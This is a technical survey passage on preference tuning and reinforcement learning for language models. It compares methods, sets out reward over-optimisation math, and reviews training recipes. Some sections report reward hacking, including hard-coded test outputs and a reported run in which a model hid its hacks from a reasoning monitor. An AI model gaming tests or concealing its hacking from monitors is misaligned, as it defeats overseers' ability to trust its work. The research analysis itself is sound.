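### Comparisons that tune each method

Giving every method the same settings can still favour some methods over others. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO's best learning rate changes with model size and that good settings for one dataset don't carry over to another. Li used one learning rate for every method at every model size. Using the same $\beta$ doesn't make the comparison fair either, since *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that $\beta$ also scales DPO's updates.

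Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight direct losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuning each over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, seven had win rates between 90% and 93%, and the eighth had a win rate of 87%.

With Llama 3.1 8B and the more varied UltraFeedback data, the four pairwise losses scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard. These losses, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the gap between two responses. The four pointwise losses, which also push each response up or down separately, scored between 13.5 and 17.3. If the grouping were irrelevant, the chance of every pairwise loss beating every pointwise one would be 1 in 70. SimPO scored highest, although it was the worst of Li's 20 losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that pointwise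 losses waste some of the model's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't improve their order.

Tuning could matter more than any of these differences. On the Reddit summaries, changing $\beta$ from 1 to its best value added 7 points for ORPO and 43 for ASFT, a pointwise loss. ORPO's main attraction is that it combines SFT and preference training in one stage, but it did much better with a separate SFT stage and no imitation term in its loss. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was then 24.1%, compared with 14.8% for the original single-stage version.

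Newer losses' advantage over DPO also tends to disappear when DPO gets the same tuning. *AdaDPO* (2026) introduces a variant of DPO and tunes both methods over 16 settings. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 42.9% and the variant 41.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to tune online methods as well. It compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, all using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with up to 27 settings per algorithm on each task. The table shows, for some of the better-known methods, how often a larger Gemma judge preferred the trained model to the SFT model.

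| Method | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, with fresh preferences | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

The first three are hard to tell apart. The judge compared only 200 pairs of responses for each model, so each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points, and the team estimated that the judge was right only about 70% of the time. But PPO's deficit on summaries is too large to attribute to sampling noise. IPO matched DPO on one task and scored 18 points lower on the other. DPO's good result agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that DPO performs about as well as GRPO when it trains on fresh answers, but it is little evidence of how DPO performs on a fixed dataset.

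PPO's poor result conflicts with Ivison and colleagues' study, where it slightly beat offline DPO on a larger model. The sweep varied PPO's learning rate, penalty and sampling temperature but not $\lambda$, so a better value model may have been possible. Studies also disagree about GRPO. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), REINFORCE trained the most accurate search agent, while GRPO often collapsed.

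Chat rankings can also depend on the judge. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-scored the Llama 3 8B models released with the SimPO paper on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. All the preference-trained models it tested scored below the SFT model they started from, though they had done well on two other chat benchmarks.

### Safety and unfamiliar prompts

One set of experiments provides both the clearest evidence for the sceptics and some of the clearest evidence against them. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B with SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO, then tested the models on material unlike the original preference data.

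In one test, models trained on Reddit summaries had to summarise news articles. Llama's win rate against human-written summaries was 36% after SFT on the Reddit data and 83% after SFT on news summaries from a stronger model. On those news summaries, DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO scored between 79% and 83%, so none of them improved on SFT. Changing the data moved the win rate by 47 points, while the choice among the five methods moved it by about 5. About a tenth of the summaries followed the stronger model's stock template, a drawback the judge overlooked.

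To test safety, they trained on cybercrime prompts and tested on prompts about violence, measuring the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. OLMo scored 96% after SFT on a stronger model's responses to prompts about violence. Further training with KTO on the same material left the score at 96%, but DPO reduced it to 63%. Both runs used the same starting model, prompts and responses, so the choice of loss made a difference of more than 30 points. Razin and colleagues had seen DPO undo refusals in a similar way.

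KTO isn't the safer choice in general, because the effect of a loss evidently depends on what the model has already learned. When OLMo was trained on only the cybercrime preferences, without SFT, KTO scored 76% on the violence prompts and DPO scored 58%. After SFT on a mixture of both kinds of prompt, the two scored about the same. On Llama, KTO scored 71% without SFT and 36% after SFT on the cybercrime data. The moderation tool also doesn't check whether a response is useful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

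### An experiment that could settle the question

These studies largely agree that, on narrow tasks, changing the data or tuning the settings has a larger effect than replacing DPO with a newer direct loss. They disagree about how much a poor choice of loss can worsen results, and about whether online methods keep their advantage on larger models. Much of the disagreement could come from unequal tuning, but nobody can separate the effects of tuning and model size while each study uses different models, data and judges.

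A better test would vary the loss, the dataset and the model size together, with at least one model well above 7 billion parameters. Every offline method would train on the same answers, with SFT using the preferred ones. The online methods would use the same prompts and the same source of scores. Each method would get an equal tuning budget, and the test would measure correctness separately from format. The datasets should be ones a developer might seriously choose between, since a very bad one would make data look more important than it is in practice.

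It would also need many more repeats. If scores vary by two points between runs, detecting a two-point difference between two methods with 80% probability takes about 16 runs of each. That is affordable for offline training at the sizes Li used. A 7B DPO run took 6 GPU-hours, so 16 runs would cost less than $300 at Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour.

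## What happens when the reward is wrong

Most of the comparisons so far assumed the reward was correct. But a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a checker tests only part of what a developer wants, so a policy can raise its score without getting better. Direct methods such as DPO train no separate reward model, but they learn from the same fallible judgments, and experiments show that they fail in much the same way.

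### A rare answer that scores too well

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of answer. A reward model correctly scores ordinary answers 0 and good ones 1. The third kind is so rare that the preference data hardly contain it, and the reward model scores it 3 when its true value is −1. The reference model writes the three kinds 79.9%, 20% and 0.1% of the time. The table shows how the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty changes as developers weaken the penalty.

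| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 1.02 | 5.06 |
| Probability of the overrated answer | 0.1% | 1.5% | 4.3% | 15% | 77% |
| Average score from the reward model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 2.52 |
| Average true reward | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.58 |

At first, most of the gain comes from good answers. Then the overrated answer dominates, and the true reward falls while the score keeps rising, which is called reward over-optimisation. The calculation is the same whether developers approach the policy with PPO, by sampling, or with DPO, by fitting comparisons from judges who overrate the same kind of answer by the same amount.

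### Measuring the peak

Testing what happens when a real model is optimised against a wrong reward takes a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting them by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either with PPO or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

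With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. The team fitted the first formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

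For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where the slope is zero, at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$. At $k$ times that distance, the policy keeps a fraction $k(1 - \log k)$ of the peak gain. A run that stops at twice the best KL divergence therefore keeps 92% of the gain, and one that stops at half of it keeps 95%. At four times the best divergence, the run keeps 61%, and at about 7.4 times it has lost the entire gain. Developers therefore need to know only roughly where the peak is.

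Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus such noise, choosing high scores partly selects for responses whose noise happens to be positive. The true reward then rises more slowly than the score, but it doesn't fall. If the noise has half the variance of the true reward, for example, two-thirds of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall requires either a different kind of noise or a different kind of fault, such as the systematic one in the table.

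Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy didn't over-optimise any sooner: the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

The study left open how the safe divergence depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. They prove that, in a simplified model with independent rewards, a policy trained on $M$ comparisons within a KL budget $K$ can gain at most

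$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The first limit holds because a policy close to the reference model can't be very selective. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data say nothing about any others. With $p = 0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, a KL budget above 8.7 brings no further benefit. Doubling the data raises that limit by only 0.7, and the largest possible gain by about 4%.

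They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and it held when they added random errors to the labels. The proof assumes that the comparisons give no information about answers they don't include, which is too pessimistic for a neural network. Still, the good fit suggests that a developer with little preference data should keep the policy close to its starting point.

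### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones.

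With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Runs with a weak constraint often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, and the smallest model's win rate began to fall almost at once. IPO showed the least over-optimisation, with little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a plain quadratic in $d$, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

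DPO's policy determines its implicit reward, so an error in the reward is also an error in the policy. Xu and colleagues' three-response example showed that minimising DPO's loss can also move most of the probability to an answer that wasn't in any comparison. In a small test with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF all moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

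In reinforcement learning, an unseen answer usually becomes more likely only if the policy samples it and the reward model scores it too highly. DPO can make an unseen answer more likely even if it is never scored. DPO therefore avoids the search for high-scoring mistakes, but it also has no step that could show that a new answer is bad.

### Why answers get longer

A bias towards length is the easiest fault in a reward to exploit, because judges often favour longer answers slightly and every model can learn to write more. Suppose judges choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model turns those odds of 1.5 into a reward gap of $\log 1.5$, and the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If both answers were equally likely at first, the longer one ends up with a probability of 60% at $\beta = 1$, 69% at $\beta = 0.5$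 and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$. The last of these is an ordinary setting, and the effect is as strong in DPO as in PPO.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted DPO's implicit reward. Length predicted it best in the smallest model, and better under tight KL budgets than loose ones. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one that must stay close to the reference model, learns the simplest feature of the preferred answers first. If so, a strong KL penalty can limit the total damage while making length a larger part of what the model learns.

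### When a checker makes mistakes

A checker can pass a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or fail a right one, which is a false negative. Let $f_+$ and $f_-$ be the rates of these errors, and suppose they strike at random. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, its average reward is $p(1 - f_-) + (1-p)f_+$, and the gradient is

$$(1 - f_+ - f_-)\,\nabla_\theta p$$

With 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, training still moves in the right direction on average, at 85% of the speed it would have with error-free rewards. Average progress stops only when the two rates add up to 1, and reverses when they exceed 1.

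Random errors also add noise. A group of eight wrong answers would normally have no effect on GRPO, but with a false positive rate of 5%, there is a 34% chance that at least one passes. If only one passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest GRPO can give at that group size.

Systematic errors in the reward are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to exploit them. If a programming task has three tests, a program can pass by printing the three expected outputs. Reinforcing every answer that passes tends to preserve the ratio of real solutions to hard-coded ones. If the model starts out writing a real solution 20% of the time and hard-coding the outputs 1% of the time, about 5% of its answers end up hard-coded. On a harder task, where it starts out writing a real solution 0.1% of the time and still hard-codes 1% of the time, the figure is about 91%. Cheating is therefore most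 likely to take over on difficult problems, which are also the ones that GRPO emphasises by dividing by the standard deviation.

Lighter methods have the same fault. Rejection sampling keeps a hard-coded program and trains the model to imitate it with full weight. DPO treats the program as the preferred answer in every pair where the other answer fails. SFT trains the model to copy it if the developer used the same tests to select demonstrations.

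False negatives do affect the methods differently. Suppose one answer in a group of eight passes, six are wrong, and the last is right but in a format the checker doesn't recognise. Rejection sampling just discards the last answer, while GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.38 and makes it less likely. If the checker always rejects that format, the model learns to avoid it. This is harmless if the format is just a way of writing fractions, but harmful if the checker is rejecting a valid method of solution.

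Researchers have also found that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason makes them exploit flawed specifications more often. A model that learns to cheat in coding environments can go on to attempt sabotage in other settings.

### Rewards chosen at random

If the reward is a coin flip, its false positive and false negative rates add up to 1 and the average policy gradient is zero. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Rewarding only incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones raised it by 29.1. The same false rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

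"Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR" traces the effect of random rewards to clipping in GRPO. Without clipping, the random updates would cancel out. Clipping removes some of them, and the rest favour what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to reason by writing Python code, without running it. The share of its answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% during training, and the habit happens to help on mathematics. Random rewards do not improve a model that has no useful habit to strengthen.

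*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had seen many of the test problems in pretraining. The model could often complete a MATH-500 problem word for word when given the first 60%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. The two explanations are compatible, since training could strengthen both a habit and the recall of memorized problems. A gain by Qwen2.5 on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a reward is sound, and developers should include a random-reward control and a second model family.

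### The Gemini 4 Argon case

A penalty for cheating is part of the reward, so a model can game it too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results of one small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The reward in this run took account of the model's written reasoning, and the run didn't contribute to any production model.

During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms associated with it became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

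An example shows how a penalty could have this effect. Suppose a model gives four answers to a task. Two are honest failures, which score 0, and two use shortcuts that pass the tests. One shortcut is undisclosed and scores 1. The other is disclosed, and a penalty lowers its score to 0.5. The group's mean is 0.375, so the advantages are +0.625 for the undisclosed shortcut, +0.125 for the disclosed one and −0.375 for each honest failure. Training still reinforces both shortcuts, but it reinforces the undisclosed one five times as strongly.

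In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning its hacking, but weaker evidence that such training caused the extra hacking, which ordinary pressure to pass the tests could also produce.

### Comparing the remedies

A KL penalty is the standard protection, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, and a stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. In DPO, $\beta$ also affects how far the policy moves, but performance still rises and then falls as the policy moves further.

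Early stopping needs a measure of quality that training doesn't optimise. The reward model's score is unsuitable because it keeps rising after quality has peaked. DPO's own statistics don't help either. For models of a given size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and how accurately the implicit reward ranked preference pairs. A developer therefore has to generate answers at intervals and have people or an independent judge assess them, which makes DPO somewhat less convenient.

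A reward ensemble combines the scores of several reward models and gives less reward to answers on which they disagree. If three models score an answer 3, 0.5 and −1, using the lowest score keeps the policy from exploiting the first model's mistake. But if all three learned from judges who favour long answers, they will all overrate such answers, and taking the minimum won't correct this. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles are also awkward to combine with DPO, because each extra reward model would be another policy to train.

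Length penalties address one known bias, the one towards long answers. When Rafailov and colleagues added a penalty to DPO's loss, the 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised, perhaps more than without it, and did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL divergence. It won more often once they corrected the comparison for length. The penalty is worth using if long answers are the main problem, but the policy can still exploit other faults in the reward.

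Of these remedies, only fresh preference labels add information about the policy's new answers. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. Aouad and colleagues' logarithmic law suggests that extra data helps little, but their theory assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without knowing anything about the rewards. Labelling the answers that the current policy now favours should be more efficient, because overrated answers turn up among them. In the three-answer example, the bad answer appears once in a thousand samples from the reference model and about once in seven from the policy at $\beta = 0.5$. Iterative DPO can use such labels as easily as PPO can, provided that they come from people or a better judge, since the old reward model would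 overrate the same answers again.

Developers can also limit how long training relies on a reward that is easy to game. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's open post-training recipe, starts reinforcement learning with mathematics and code, whose checkers are hardest to fool, and leaves general preferences until last. The team assesses each reward by how much room the model has to exploit it. Instruction following comes early even though a language model judges it, because the starting model already met most of the judge's criteria, and the team saw no serious hacking at that stage.

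## How current models order the stages and what each stage adds

Rufus-Air's developers used imitation, checkable rewards and learned preferences in sequence, and several other teams do the same. Developers who treat these methods as stages of one process have to decide what order to run them in and how long to spend on each.

The main reason to start with SFT is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the policy sometimes produces. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one. If SFT on worked solutions raises the success rate to 10%, that chance becomes 81%. SFT also teaches the model a fixed answer format, so a checker can find the answer.

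### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024, set a pattern for open models by running SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The institute kept this order for its later Olmo models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the fullest version so far in *Olmo 3*, and released the data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final models. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly.

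For Olmo 3 Think, SFT used about 2.3 million examples, most of them with reasoning written by other models, and DPO used up to 200,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Programs checked the responses in the first three areas, and a language model judged the chat responses. Training used a version of GRPO with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. The team released the 32-billion-parameter model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

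| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
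| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO improved mathematics, programming, chat and factual recall, but lowered both instruction-following scores by about three points. The drop on IFEval may be smaller, because another table in the same report gives scores of 83.7 before DPO and 82.3 after.

Reinforcement learning more than recovered that loss. Some of the gain on IFEval comes from practice on similar material, because the training prompts included the same kinds of constraints. The skill also generalised, since the model's score on IFBench, which uses constraints it hadn't trained on, nearly doubled after DPO. Most of the gain in mathematics came after the first release, and the team stopped at 2,300 steps because it ran out of compute, before the scores had levelled off.

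By the end of the longer run, reinforcement learning had added to DPO's gains in mathematics but erased its gains in chat, returning the AlpacaEval score to exactly its SFT level. Factual recall had fallen below its SFT level. Ettinger and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off on the 7-billion-parameter model, where training on instruction following alone raised the IFEval score and lowered the AlpacaEval score. Mixing in chat prompts prevented the drop in that experiment, but evidently not in the longer 32-billion-parameter run.

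The gain from each stage also depends heavily on the starting model. Olmo 3.1 Instruct, at the same size, scored 8.2 on AIME 2025 after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore added 34.6 points, compared with 7.4 for Think over the whole of its longer run. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and went through a second round of SFT on answers without the reasoning, so reinforcement learning may have partly restored a skill that the second round had suppressed.

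### Preference pairs from a strong and a weak model

For Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the institute had several models answer each prompt and had a language model judge the answers. This was harder for Think, because few open models have visible reasoning. Instead, Ettinger and colleagues took every preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model from the same family, and used no judge. They call the approach delta learning because it relies on the difference between the two answers more than on the quality of either.

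They tested this on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, comparing DPO on the pairs with further SFT on the preferred answers alone:

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 |
| More SFT, on the preferred answers | 64.5 | 52.8 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 |

Training the model to imitate the preferred answers lowered all ten scores, even though the model that wrote them averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks. The same answers became useful once DPO contrasted them with bad ones. The team suggests that imitation lowered the scores because the model had already trained on better demonstrations. Another possible reason is that DPO's gradient subtracts one answer's contribution from the other's, so whatever the two Qwen models have in common, such as their style, largely cancels, whereas SFT makes the model copy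 the style too. Either way, the result is good evidence that DPO can do something imitation can't, at least for a model that has already had a great deal of SFT.

The team did use a judge for some of Instruct's pairs. At first, it replaced the old judge and answering models with better ones, but the resulting model was no better or even worse. Most of the new answering models wrote good answers, so the preferred and rejected answers barely differed. The pairs became useful when the team included answers from weak models for every prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

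Performance rose and then fell as the number of pairs grew, so the team tuned that number just as it tuned the learning rate. Adding more programming prompts even lowered the programming scores. For chat, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens, because the larger Qwen model wrote longer answers and DPO would otherwise have taught the model being trained to do the same.

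### Reinforcement learning with and without DPO first

If DPO and reinforcement learning are complementary, using both should give better results than using either alone. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning in each case.

| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | IFEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 | 45.8 |
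| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 | 48.6 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 | 42.7 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 | 50.2 |

The full sequence scored highest, 2.2 points above reinforcement learning without DPO. DPO alone added 2.6 points and reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, while the two together added 4.0, nearly the sum of their separate gains. The paper says that reinforcement learning yields greater improvements after DPO than straight after SFT, but on these averages it added slightly less, 1.4 points instead of 1.8. The full sequence still finished ahead because DPO gave the model a higher starting point.

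The lead is uncertain because each row comes from a single evaluation run. About a third of the lead comes from GPQA, the noisiest benchmark in the team's suite. The model trained with DPO also had an extra training stage and an extra source of answers. The team didn't give the other model more reinforcement learning to compensate, though doing so might have closed the gap.

### What each stage cost

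The 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days to train, of which post-training took nine. The table converts the team's figures into GPU-hours.

| Stage | Setup | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 256 GPUs for 36 hours, at each of four learning rates | 9,200 per run |
| DPO | 64 GPUs for up to 18 hours, at each learning rate | At most 1,150 per run |
| RL, to 750 steps | 224 GPUs for about 5 days | 27,000 |
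| RL, to 2,300 steps | 224 GPUs for a further 21 days | 113,000 |

A DPO run used at most an eighth of the compute of an SFT run and about a twenty-fourth of the compute of the first reinforcement learning run, which lasted 750 steps. Yet it raised the AIME 2025 score more than that reinforcement learning run did. The DPO figure excludes the compute Qwen used to write two long answers to every prompt. Other teams can reuse those answers once they are stored, whereas each reinforcement learning run has to generate its own.

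Generating answers also took most of the reinforcement learning compute, about five times as much as training on them, and the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting. Answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the longest reached 32,000. The team therefore sent new weights to the generating machines in the middle of answers instead of waiting for each answer to finish. This made generation up to four times as fast without lowering accuracy, although the beginning and end of an answer then came from slightly different policies.

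SFT can use more compute than reinforcement learning. For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues ran SFT on 512 GPUs for about 13 days, or 160,000 GPU-hours, more than any other stage that they could account for. The model's scores levelled off during the first of three passes over the data, and they built the later stages on a checkpoint from about halfway through the run, so nearly half of that compute was unnecessary in hindsight.

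### Preferences at the end

Two recipes from 2026 leave out DPO and move preferences to the end. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe a small reasoning model from the company Zyphra. It has 8 billion parameters but uses only about 0.7 billion for each token. After SFT, it went through four stages of reinforcement learning:

| Stage | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
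| Mathematics and puzzles | 232 | Checker |
| 400 kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty | 400 | Checker |
| Mathematics and code | 848 | Checker |
| Chat and instruction following | 384 | Reward model, with a check on instructions |

About 80% of the steps used checkable rewards. The team chose this order to get as much reasoning ability as possible from reliable signals before training on preferences. In the second stage, the software makes a puzzle harder when the model solves it more than 70% of the time, and easier when every answer in a group is wrong. This keeps a mix of right and wrong answers in most groups.

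The first three stages also replace GRPO's advantage with one that divides by the group's mean reward:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\mu}$$

With two right answers out of eight, each right answer gets +3 and each wrong one gets −1. Subtracting the mean alone gives an average update of $\nabla p$ in a large group, where $p$ is the success rate, so this version gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p$$

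Training therefore maximises the logarithm of the success rate. An extra percentage point of success gets a weight of 20 on a problem the model solves 5% of the time, 2 on one it solves half the time and about 1 on one it solves 95% of the time. GRPO's weights for the same three problems are 4.6, 2 and 4.6, so it emphasises very easy problems as much as very hard ones. With groups of 16, the size ZAYA1-8B used, the weight of 20 falls to about 11 because many groups contain no right answer.

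The report doesn't establish how much the final stage reduces reasoning ability. Its headline comparisons with much larger models on mathematics and code use the checkpoint from before the chat stage.

Rufus-Air has seven stages of reinforcement learning after SFT. The table shows one of the benchmarks that each stage targeted.

| Stage | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 |
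| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Multi-challenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General tool use | Tau2-Bench, retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| Learned preferences | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

The last stage trains the model with GRPO against an open reward model. Chang and colleagues chose GRPO over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's own answers rather than to a fixed dataset. They also wanted to shorten the model's answers, which had grown over the earlier stages without becoming more useful. The prompts come from an old dataset of human preferences, but the team used none of its labels in training.

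They didn't run DPO for comparison, so the recipe isn't evidence that online training worked better, but it does show that the online stage is hard to set up. With one set of prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. With an unfiltered version of the set they eventually used, coding and instruction following got worse. Even after the gain in the table, Rufus-Air scored lower on creative writing than GLM-4.5-Air, the official post-trained version of the same base model, which scored 60.3.

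### Distillation before reinforcement learning, and alternating stages

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report from Meta, describes a model for agents that run on consumer hardware. The model's training uses on-policy distillation where Olmo 3 uses DPO, with Muse Spark, a larger Meta model, as the teacher. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from checkers, reward models and completed tasks. According to the report, reinforcement learning consistently works better after this middle stage than directly after SFT, but the report gives no figures for the comparison.

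Olmo 3's DPO stage and Muse Glimmer's distillation stage use different losses, but both bring in information from a stronger model just before reinforcement learning, and both make negative updates, which SFT never does. Distillation requires access to a teacher's token probabilities throughout training, but a developer with only stored text from a stronger model can still use DPO.

*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes Violetto, a one-billion-parameter model for mathematics only. After training on millions of filtered solutions, Violetto alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning instead of following a fixed sequence, and each round targets what the current checkpoint still does badly. Later reinforcement learning rounds use a value model to assign credit within long answers, so group averages haven't replaced value models everywhere. Violetto scored 94.0%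 on AIME 2026, but outside mathematics it can misread a request or answer a mathematical question that the user didn't ask.

| Model | Order after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 | SFT, DPO, RL |
| ZAYA1-8B | SFT, RL with checkers, RL for chat and instructions |
| Rufus-Air | SFT, RL for reasoning and code, instructions, agents, then preferences |
| Muse Glimmer | SFT, on-policy distillation, RL with several kinds of reward |
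| Violetto | Distillation from solutions, then SFT and RL in turn |

Developers can also train separate experts in different domains, instead of training one model on the skills in sequence, and then merge the experts by on-policy distillation from all of them. Chang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V4, a large open-weight model from 2026, for this approach. It could keep later stages from overwriting earlier ones, though they didn't try it.

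Closed laboratories rarely publish the order of their stages or the scores after each one. OpenAI gave dataset sizes and detailed settings for InstructGPT in 2022, but Chang and colleagues complain that accounts of post-training now often read more like a system card than a reproducible recipe. The *Muse Glimmer 30B* report gives indirect evidence about Meta's larger model, Muse Spark. Glimmer's demonstrations came from several of Spark's training runs, some using reinforcement learning from human feedback and others using reinforcement learning for reasoning and tool use. Meta therefore used both on Spark, but the report doesn't give their order or their separate contributions.

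### When developers skip preference tuning

Many open reasoning models have no preference stage. Ettinger and colleagues note that OpenThoughts3 and s1 used only SFT, while SmolLM3 used SFT and preference tuning but no reinforcement learning. By their account, developers usually left out preference tuning because they thought its purpose was to make a model more pleasant to talk to, which gave teams that cared only about mathematics and code little reason to include it. Olmo 3's results challenge that view, since DPO also improved its performance in mathematics and programming.

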